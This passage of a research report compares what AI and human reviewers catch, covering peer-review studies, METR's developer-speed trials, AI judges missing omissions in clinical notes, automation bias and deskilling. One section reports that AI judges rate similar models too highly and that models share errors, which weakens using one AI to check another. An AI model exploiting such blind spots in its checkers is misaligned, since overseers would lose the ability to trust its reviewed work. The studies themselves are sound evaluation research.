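| It overlooked points that a human would likely have caught | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It found concerns that a human would have had difficulty catching | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It changed the respondent's view of the paper | 13.8% | 55.6% |

These answers suggest that AI and human reviewers notice different things, which is a good reason to use both. They don't support replacing human reviewers with AI, because AI alone would miss the points that only humans catch. They also don't show that human reviewers catch more overall. The percentages measure how many people agreed with a statement, not how many errors reviewers found or missed. A committee member could agree with the first statement because of a single overlooked point.

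The ratings of thoroughness are an even poorer measure of detection rate. Suppose a paper contains ten real errors. One reviewer writes twenty comments and identifies three of the errors, while another writes five comments and identifies four. The first review looks more thorough, but its detection rate is 30% and the second's is 40%. Readers can notice that a review missed an error only if they already know about the error. The rating for identifying technical errors has the same weakness, because respondents had no list of the errors in each paper.

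Biswas and colleagues tested detection separately by planting errors in published papers. Their system caught 63.9% of the 783 errors. No human reviewers took the same test, so the result does not show whether the respondents' preference for AI was justified.

Who responded may also have affected the comparison. People answered voluntarily, and authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors generally rate reviews more harshly, this mix would make human reviews look worse. It cannot explain the whole difference, since authors favoured AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

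### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can misjudge AI's effect even on their own work. In early 2025, METR timed 16 experienced open-source developers on 246 tasks from their own projects, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer), as restated in METR (2026).

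Lijo reanalysed the data and found a slowdown of either 19% or 24%, depending on the method of averaging. The data are also consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. But the developers were wrong to believe that AI had sped them up on average, even though they had done the work themselves.

The slowdown has probably ended. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the ten developers who had been in the first trial and 4% less among the newcomers. Both confidence intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data unreliable. It thinks the real speed-up is probably larger, because many developers refused to work without AI or held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. In surveys, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for that reason.

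An organisation that delays comparing AI and human reviewers may face the same difficulty. Once people rely on a tool, few will want to work without it for a fair test, and those who agree may not be typical.

Workers have since reported larger benefits from AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, who typically said that AI tripled their speed and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Large gains are plausible because today's tools are much better than those of early 2025, but the survey cannot confirm their size.

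METR measured how long developers worked, not how many errors they caught. Developers can check a clock, but managers have no comparable way to track missed errors, so there is little reason to expect their impressions of AI reviewers to be more accurate than developers' impressions of their own working time.

### From individuals to organisations

These studies tested individuals who weighed advice, bet small sums, rated reviews or estimated their own speed. None followed an organisation deciding whether to replace its reviewers. Such a decision may involve budgets, suppliers, lawyers and several layers of management, any of which could offset or reinforce one person's misplaced trust.

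An older survey suggests that organisations use algorithms too little. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites this 2003 survey of 240 firms, in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting and those that did made fewer forecasting errors. The survey was about forecasting and predates language models by many years. By contrast, many executives in Davenport and Srinivasan's more recent survey had cut jobs in anticipation of what AI would do. But they may have been betting on future systems rather than believing that today's AI already checks work as well as people do.

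The experiments suggest that who makes the decision matters. Senior managers usually choose between AI and other people's judgment, and they seldom see individual errors. Both conditions favoured the algorithm in the laboratory. Reviewers would compare the AI with themselves and see more of its mistakes, so they are likely to be more sceptical. For this reason alone, one firm could adopt an AI system that another rejects, without either having measured its detection rate.

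## Direct comparisons of what AI and human reviewers catch

An ideal comparison would give people and AI the same work, containing known errors, and count what each catches. Recent studies of language models as reviewers each do only part of this. In some, people and AI reviewed the same papers, but nobody had a complete list of the errors. In others, researchers planted errors, but only AI looked for them. None of these studies can therefore show whether people or AI catch more. They do show that the two catch largely different things, and that AI reviewers often fail to notice missing information.

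### How scientists rated each criticism

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared the published human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals with reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models read each manuscript as it stood before peer review, along with its supplementary files and code. The researchers split the reviews into 2,960 criticisms, and 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each one was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

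| Reviewer | Criticisms rated correct | Criticisms rated correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best-rated human, but their correct criticisms were more often important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 beat the best-rated human by a statistically significant margin. The other two models were level with that reviewer, and all three beat the worst-rated human. A journal that replaced its weakest reviewer with one of these systems would probably have received better criticisms on average.

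However, these percentages cover only the criticisms each reviewer wrote, so they don't measure how many of a paper's errors the reviewer caught. The researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms. AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms, and human reviews averaged 8.8. A reviewer who mentions only a few strong points will have a higher share of good ones. In total, the best-rated humans received 544 ratings of "correct, significant and well supported", while GPT-5.2 received 259.

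The limit also seems to have kept AI from reporting some of what it could find. In a follow-up test on 78 papers, a newer model, GPT-5.4, raised 27% of the good human criticisms when it could make five points and 42% when it could make fifteen. The quality of its points did not fall at the higher limit, although another AI system graded them.

All 82 papers were eventually published, so the comparison leaves out papers that reviewers rejected for serious flaws.

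### What each side found alone

About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews. The scientists rated 81.8% of these correct, close to the 84.4% for AI criticisms that a person had also made. They rated 58% of the unmatched criticisms highly significant, against 64% of the matched ones. The AI reviewers were therefore finding real problems that the journals' reviewers had not mentioned.

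Together, the three AI reviewers raised only 46% of the criticisms that people made and 59% of the good ones, so a journal that relied on the models alone would have lost about two in five of its reviewers' good criticisms. In 83% of cases, the models commented on the same part of the paper as the human reviewers, but they often objected to something else.

Human reviewers also differ a lot from each other. One human reviewer raised about 26% of another's criticisms, and one AI reviewer raised about 27% of a human's. By this measure, a journal with three human reviewers could replace one of them with AI and lose little variety.

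Replacing all three would be different, because the AI reviewers tended to repeat each other. Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point in 20.9% of pairs from two AI reviewers, compared with 3.4% of pairs from two human reviewers.

That sixfold gap exists partly because the AI reviews are shorter. Two nine-point reviews produce 81 pairs of points, but if each point matches at most one point in the other review, only 9 pairs, or 11%, can match. Two four-point reviews produce 16 pairs, of which up to 4, or 25%, can match. The human overlap is about 30% of its possible maximum and the AI overlap is more than 80%, so the gap is closer to threefold after adjusting for length.

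The human figure is also uncertain. An AI judge decided which criticisms matched. In a check against 164 hand-labelled pairs, the judge wrongly matched about 3% of the unrelated pairs, and real matches between human reviewers are about as rare. The researchers corrected for these errors, but the corrected figure depends heavily on that small check.

### When human comments are the answer key

Some studies use human reviewers' comments as the list of errors and measure how many of those errors AI also finds. AI cannot beat the reviewers on such a test because it gets no credit for errors they missed.

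The lowest scores come from Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*. Many software projects now contain instruction files, which tell AI coding agents such things as which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. No automatic test can show whether such an instruction is true, useful or out of date, so projects depend on reviewers to catch bad ones. The researchers collected 1,912 concerns that people had raised about changes to these files and checked that the concerns were valid. They then ran three AI review tools on the same changes, with access to the whole project:

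| Tool | Model | Human concerns recovered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.9% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 1.3% |
| All three together | | 6.9% |

The benchmark contains only concerns that people raised, so it can show that AI misses much of what people catch, but not what AI catches that people miss, as Yang and colleagues note. It also lacks a human baseline. If one reviewer of a *Nature*-family paper raises only a quarter of another's criticisms, a second programmer might also have missed most of the concerns in the benchmark.

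The researchers say the scores are low because AI misses questions of judgment, but from their own figures, this seems to be only part of the explanation. Formatting needs little judgment, and AI reviewers raise it more often than any other subject when they comment on instruction files in practice. Yet OpenCode recovered only 2 of the 76 formatting concerns, and the other two tools recovered none. The tools may have raised different formatting points from those people raised. They also ran their ordinary review commands, and 69% of changes in the wider collection from which the benchmark was drawn also altered other files, most often code. Nearly a third of Codex's reviews were under 600 characters.

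The results are still hard to dismiss, because the programmers who wrote the changes had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three tools missed. The researchers had counted such action as one sign that a concern was valid, which raises the figure. AI tools do much better on ordinary code. Yang and colleagues cite one benchmark in which single tools recovered 20% to 32% of known concerns, and another in which the best tool scored over 70%.

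Newer models have not always done better on this kind of test. In the 78-paper follow-up, with a limit of five points per review, Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39.0% of the good human criticisms, against 38.4% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 raised fewer than GPT-5.2 (27% against 32%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised far fewer than Gemini 3.0 Pro (14% against 38%). GPT-5.4 also had the highest share of good points of any model tested, so it may have been more selective. All of these models now have successors, for which the results may not hold.

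### Errors that AI caught and people missed

Student projects in statistics provide some of the clearest examples of AI finding what people overlooked. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 72 projects from a graduate course at the University of Michigan, in which students fitted models of hidden processes, such as the spread of a disease, to real data. About five other students reviewed each project, and the instructor checked their points and added more. Four versions of an AI reviewer, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then reviewed the same reports and code.

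Each of the four AI versions raised 32% to 36% of the points that human reviewers raised. But the version with no special instructions also raised six or seven major issues per project that no person had raised. The researchers checked some of these by hand and confirmed several serious bugs that all four versions had found and every human reviewer had missed. In one project, the code calculated the number of people losing immunity from the number infected instead of the number recovered, so the program ran without an error message but gave wrong results.

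The human reviewers had the code too, but people reviewing such work seldom read it closely. Scientists also repeatedly praised the AI reviewers of the *Nature*-family papers for checking statistics and reading source code. One was impressed that GPT-5.2 had compared a paper's equations with its code, and admitted to not doing this regularly because it takes so long. AI's advantage here may come as much from doing slow checks that people often skip as from skill, which is a good reason to give it this part of the work.

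Lee and colleagues verified only selected findings, so nobody knows how many of the AI's other new points were right. An AI system also decided which points matched. The researchers checked its matches and judged 75% clearly correct and 7% wrong, with the rest open to dispute. The human reviewers were students, so experienced statisticians might have caught more of the bugs.

### Why pooling helps although models share errors

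Planting errors in papers avoids the problem of using human comments as the answer key. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers by changing or deleting text. The models had found nearly all of an earlier, easier set. Of the 100 harder errors, GPT-5.5 found the most, 71, and the commercial tool Reviewer3 found the fewest, 30. All the systems together found 93. Litvak cites a separate study of papers in eight subject areas in which the best set-up found 71.6% of planted errors.

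No people took the test, so a score of 71 could be far better or far worse than a human reviewer's. Litvak also did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and around seven of those 51 matched a planted error. Some of the others may have identified real flaws in the original papers, but someone would have to read them all to find out. An AI judge decided which of the 3,641 comments from the 11 systems in the results matched a planted error, and Litvak only spot-checked its decisions.

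The gain from 71 to 93 is surprising, because other research shows that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them.

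Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. A company that uses one model to check another could therefore overrate the work if the two models are similar.

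These findings are compatible with Litvak's. The systems in that test strongly tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all 11 missing a given error would have been the product of their individual miss rates, or about 1 in 6,500. Together they would almost certainly have found all 100 errors, but they missed seven. Pooling still helped because the systems didn't all miss exactly the same errors.

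The rule for combining the systems also matters. Litvak counted an error as found if any one system found it. Under a majority vote, an error that only one system noticed would get through. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. At least one model was right on 95% of the 1,000 items, but the majority was right on only 72%, about the same as the best single model. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The study estimated that panels of people carried about twice as much independent information as the panel of models.

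An organisation can use the first rule only if someone can tell the one correct finding from the wrong ones. This is often possible when a reviewer points to a specific error, such as a wrong sum, which a person or program can check. Sorting the findings takes a lot of work when the reviewers produce hundreds of comments per paper.

Using different AI systems catches more errors than running one model repeatedly. Litvak ran the models three times on each paper, and the extra runs found no further errors. The commercial tool Refine.ink found 57 errors, fewer than several other systems, but it caught more of the errors GPT-5.5 missed than any of those systems did. It cost about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

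Choosing a model from a different company does not guarantee such a gain. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of openly available models, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. As the formula for joint misses implies, a less similar partner may bring no benefit if it also makes more mistakes.

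### Missing information

In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported everything they measured. Without these statements, a careful reviewer might ask whether the researchers had run many analyses and reported only the successful ones, but no system did.

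Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied omissions in medicine, where they may be the most common type of error. Some doctors now use AI to draft clinical notes from recordings of consultations. In three published audits of such notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. A common safeguard is to have a second AI system, the judge, compare the note with the transcript and flag problems.

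The researchers prepared notes that matched their transcripts, then made 293 copies that each lacked one fact and 202 that each contained one added or altered fact. They tested eight versions of a judge and counted how often each rated the faulty note below the original, counting ties as half. A judge that could not tell the notes apart would score 50%. The eight versions scored 79% to 94% on added or altered facts and 50% to 63% on missing ones.

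In practice, a judge sees only one note and has no perfect copy to compare it with. Six of the eight versions kept false alarms below 10%, but none of the six flagged more than 9.6% of the notes with a missing fact. The version that did best on missing facts in the paired test flagged 8.3% of the incomplete notes and 6.5% of the complete ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two.

Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of remedy:

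- telling the judge to check for missing information as well as false information;
- asking for a score instead of a yes or no;
- asking eight times and combining the answers;
- rewording the instructions;
- having a program search for better instructions.

None of the remedies made the judge usable. With the first, one version of the judge flagged 40% of the notes with omissions, up from 10%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 9% to 32%. It flagged more notes overall but was no better at telling good notes from bad ones.

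The AI did better when the researchers had it list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. A model can more easily give a definite answer to "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" than to "Is anything missing?", which doesn't point it to any particular text.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-ended judge, as above | 8.3% | 6.5% |
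| Separate steps for listing facts and checking each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Listing and checking within one prompt, with time to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

An ordinary judge that was given the list of facts but still had to give one overall score gained only about a third of the improvement. The rest came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact.

Even the most sensitive method missed 63% of the omissions, including 41% of those graded critical. Both methods did worst when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note. The single prompt caught 4 of these 57 cases, and the method with separate steps caught none.

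The comparison somewhat exaggerates the failure of ordinary judges, because all eight versions ran on one family of models without time to reason. Reasoning time improved the results of some prompts, and a judge from another family flagged about 20% of omissions with few false alarms. The researchers also built their test by listing facts from transcripts, which may have favoured the fact-checking method because it works in the same way. A physician who examined ten notes on which the two approaches disagreed sided with the fact-checking method every time, but was also one of the study's authors.

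The student projects offer some support for the same remedy. Three of the four AI reviewers in Lee and colleagues' study used the same checklist, which included a comparison with simpler models. One of them reported that this comparison was missing in about 13 of the 16 first-semester projects, while the reviewer without a checklist never reported it. However, only the reviewer without a checklist noticed that students in another project had changed a model's settings but never rebuilt the model, so their comparison of two models was probably meaningless. Across all 72 projects, the checklist changed which problems the AI found but did not detectably increase the share of points raised by humans that it also found.

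### Which errors seem to depend on people

Some criticisms require knowledge that is not in the document. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, the weakness scientists mentioned most often was that AI reviewers did not know a field's norms. For instance, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing every detail needed to reproduce its analysis. A specialist replied that CERN, where the work was done, keeps those details internal and that nobody expects them in a paper. The evidence for this weakness is fairly good, since it comes from 54 comments by specialists in many fields, but most of these comments concern problems the AI exaggerated, not errors it missed. The weakness may also be due as much to missing information as to the reviewer being an AI, since an AI reviewer given a project's history and its field's conventions might do better, and a person without them would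 do worse.

Judgments about meaning and purpose are another candidate. Lee and colleagues sorted the 271 human points that all four AI reviewers missed:

| What the human point concerned | Points missed by all four AI reviewers |
|---|---|
| Whether the argument held together | 79 |
| What a statistical result meant | 77 |
| Presentation, including figures and tables | 60 |
| How to improve the model | 40 |
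| Knowledge of the subject or data | 15 |

Human reviewers recognised that a flat curve meant the data could not determine a parameter, whereas an AI reviewer might treat the curve as a failed calculation. The pattern was similar for the instruction files, where the best tool recovered 4.9% of concerns about whether an instruction was correct but 2.2% of concerns about whether it belonged in the file.

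Similar results in two such different fields are suggestive, but the evidence is not firm. The table omits the points of each type that the AI did catch, so it may mainly reflect what people like to comment on. In the instruction files, both rates are so low that the difference between them matters little. Both studies also used human comments as the answer key, which leaves out any good judgment that only the AI made.

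The evidence that AI is weak at noticing omissions is stronger, because researchers removed the information themselves and knew exactly what was missing. But this doesn't show that people are good at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues did not test physicians on the notes in their study. In a separate study they cite, physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as other errors, but only a quarter to a third of each. Litvak did not give the ten psychology papers to human reviewers either, so nobody knows whether a person would have found the seven errors that every AI system missed.

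## Experiments on people who check AI output

Many organisations that adopt AI review keep a person to check its decisions, expecting them to catch what the AI misses, but experiments suggest that people catch much less once they have seen a machine's answer. Even so, someone who catches only a third of the AI's errors may be worth keeping. In some tasks, people who see AI advice do better than either people or AI alone, but in others they do worse than the AI alone.

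### Missing what the machine missed

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes two kinds of error that result from it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not detect it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it. A clerk who approves a faulty letter because the AI system did not flag it makes an omission error. A clerk who changes a correct sum because the system flagged it makes a commission error.

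Skitka measured both with 80 students using a simple flight simulator. The students followed a moving target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map for 100 events that needed a response. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka had told these students that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and map were always right.

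Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the correct information was on their screens.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for students without it. Skitka's averages imply that students with the aid responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer of the 12 where it failed. If those effects per event stayed the same, an aid that failed on more than about a fifth of events would have lowered the students' total score. The 12 events where the aid failed matter most to an organisation that keeps a person to catch the machine's failures.

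In another experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Working with a partner made no detectable difference to either kind of error, though the partner also had arithmetic problems to solve, which may have been distracting. Telling students they must verify every instruction did not help, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but it did not reduce omission errors, the kind that lets a faulty letter through.

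People follow a wrong instruction for different reasons. Some do not check it fully, some see the contrary evidence but discount it, and some look at the evidence without taking it in. A rule requiring a clerk to open the claim file before approving a letter would address only the first reason.

### Physicians with flawed advice

Professionals might do better than students at a simulator, who have little training and nothing at stake. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary medical references. Half of the physicians received the recommendations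 unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

Three assessors who did not know which advice each physician had received scored the diagnostic reasoning:

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
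| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of the three flawed recommendations. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, physicians who received wrong advice still chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the altered cases. Some may never have read the advice, so a right diagnosis doesn't always mean they spotted the error. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the averages suggest.

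The trial had no group that worked without AI. Correct advice presumably helped the physicians who received it, so part of the gap between the groups may come from that help rather than from harm caused by the errors. The result shows that trained physicians often failed to correct the AI, but it cannot show whether they would have done better without it.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of scores from three language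 models from different families.

Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9). This result is more encouraging than the one for Skitka's "Verify" prompt, perhaps because the lights marked where to look, while the prompt asked people to check everything. But physicians received both cues together, so we can't tell from the trial which one helped.

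The lights are in effect a second check by AI, and the design of the trial may have favoured it. The researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations themselves, so the other three models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. Those models are more likely to share an error that ChatGPT makes on its own, and a green light could then make physicians less careful in cases where all the models are wrong.

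Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to that of the insurer's clerks. They asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The PcMED Project's summary of the results, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, reports that the physicians left on average two thirds of the faulty drafts uncorrected. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the 20, and only one physician corrected all four.

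Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. The detection rate of one third is a rough estimate because the study included only 20 physicians and four faulty drafts. The study also did not measure how many mistakes the same physicians would make when writing replies themselves. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a person will catch the omissions that AI judges tend to miss.

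### Why rare errors are easier to miss

In these experiments, the share of items with a machine error ranged from 12% in the simulator to half in the diagnostic trials. Such errors may be far rarer in everyday work, which makes them harder to catch. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described the *low-prevalence effect*, in which people who search images for a target are more likely to miss it if targets are rare.

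*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) summarises the usual explanation for why people miss more targets when targets are rare. They demand stronger evidence before they report one, and they stop searching sooner when they have found nothing. Both changes make sense for someone who expects the next item to be sound. The changes also reduce false alarms, so a reviewer who is missing more errors may appear to have become more precise.

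The problem seems to be worst for the rarest targets. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for forbidden items, and found that players were very poor at detecting the items that appeared least often. The paper compares these items to one sign of breast cancer that appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms. A reviewer may therefore do well on common errors but often miss unusual ones.

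An accurate AI system can make errors rare for the person who checks after it. Suppose an AI system at the hypothetical insurer stops 180 of the 200 faulty letters, and a clerk then reads the rest. The clerk would see an error about once in 500 letters instead of once in 50. At the clerks' old detection rate of 80%, four faulty letters would reach customers each month. If the rate fell to 50% because errors had become rare, ten would. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, since the AI has already removed the ones it could find.

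Most of this research tested people looking for objects in pictures, so the effect may not be as large when people read letters or code. People can also catch their own mistakes when experimenters let them correct their last response, which suggests that they sometimes see the target but answer too quickly. A button that lets reviewers take back an approval might catch a few missed errors at almost no cost.

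Experimenters have also reduced the effect by adding targets and telling people immediately after each one whether they had found it. The benefit was greater for the types of target added more often. Planting errors in real work might keep reviewers alert in the same way, but planting only wrong sums would probably not make clerks better at spotting missing appeal rights.

### Detection without AI after routine use

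An organisation may also rely on its staff to take over when an AI system fails, or to provide the trusted answers used to test it. Staff cannot do either job well if working with AI has made them worse at finding errors on their own.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, and afterwards they used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 examinations done without it in the three months after. Zhou (2025) reviews the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

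Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall. In a comment quoted by Scimex, Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling".

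This measure, the adenoma detection rate, is the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, not the share of adenomas they found. Nobody re-examined the patients to find out what the doctors had missed. The study compared different patients at different times, so the rate could also have fallen because fewer of the later patients had adenomas. It did not include similar centres that went without AI over the same months, which could have shown whether the rate was falling anyway.

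The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for several differences between the patients. The later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference would have made a fall less likely. Zhou points out that other differences may remain. It is unclear whether all the later patients went without AI by random assignment, and the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects how much they find.

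Other results from the same examinations are less worrying. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the drop was not statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Doctors found six cancers before and eight after, too few to reveal a difference.

Even if AI caused the fall, three months seems a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill. They may instead have looked less carefully because they were used to prompts. Zhou describes an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes moved less across colonoscopy videos when AI marked possible growths. Budzyń and colleagues, quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, say that AI exposure "might reduce" detection in unassisted examinations. Their study justifies occasionally testing people without AI, but it does not establish how much skill they lose.

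It also doesn't show that patients are worse off with AI. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues ask whether part of that difference could arise because earlier use of AI had made doctors worse at examinations without it. Answering that question would require knowing which doctors in those trials had used AI before. At Zhou's hospital, a three-month trial found no significant difference between examinations with and without AI, and the unit stopped using the system.

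### Whether a weak checker is worth keeping

Removing physicians who miss two thirds of an AI system's errors would increase the number of errors that reach patients by about half. If physicians catch a third of the errors in the AI's drafts, about 67 of every 100 reach patients, and without physicians all 100 do. A manager may wrongly conclude from the high miss rate that little would be lost by removing them.

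That calculation assumes that the person never makes a correct output worse. In practice, people also overrule AI when it is right, and the net effect can be negative. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences in standard deviations to compare experiments with different scoring systems.

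On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. Adding a person to an AI that was already better than people lowered performance by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

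| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Removing people from the hotel task would have raised accuracy by four percentage points, but removing them from the bird task would have lowered it by 17 points and almost tripled the number of errors. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so a manager who had measured only the AI could not have told the two cases apart. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

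A newer analysis found much the same with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from the minority of experiments that also tested AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain.

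These results support removing people where measurements show that AI performs better. They also undermine the assumption that a human check can only help. But they concern average performance across many kinds of task, and the average could rise slightly even if the few most important catches were lost. Performance also varied so widely between experiments that neither average predicts what will happen in a particular office.

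Review rules can prevent some of the losses. If a clerk may add objections to a letter but may not dismiss the AI's, the clerk cannot lower the detection rate. This rule leads to more false alarms, because nobody can overrule a mistaken objection. Dividing the work may also help. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, but the experiments also differed in other ways that may explain the result.

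### People who judge before seeing the AI's answer

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The results are therefore weak evidence about how well people judge work without seeing the AI's answer. Removing a reviewer who usually agrees with the AI may let few additional errors through, but the same person might have caught many more errors by reading the work independently.

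Skitka's simulator experiment provides the clearest support for this. Students without the aid missed far fewer of the unannounced events than students with it, though they did worse on the other events. A supervisor who acted on alerts from either an unaided student or the aid would have missed almost no events. Skitka did not test that arrangement, and a student watching gauges is doing a very different task from a clerk reading letters.

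Results from tests with language models are less clear. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, asked 70 US physicians to diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis before answering. Others answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise their answer.

| How the physicians worked | Average score |
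|---|---|
| Without AI | 75% |
| Own answer first, then AI | 82% |
| AI's answer first | 85% |

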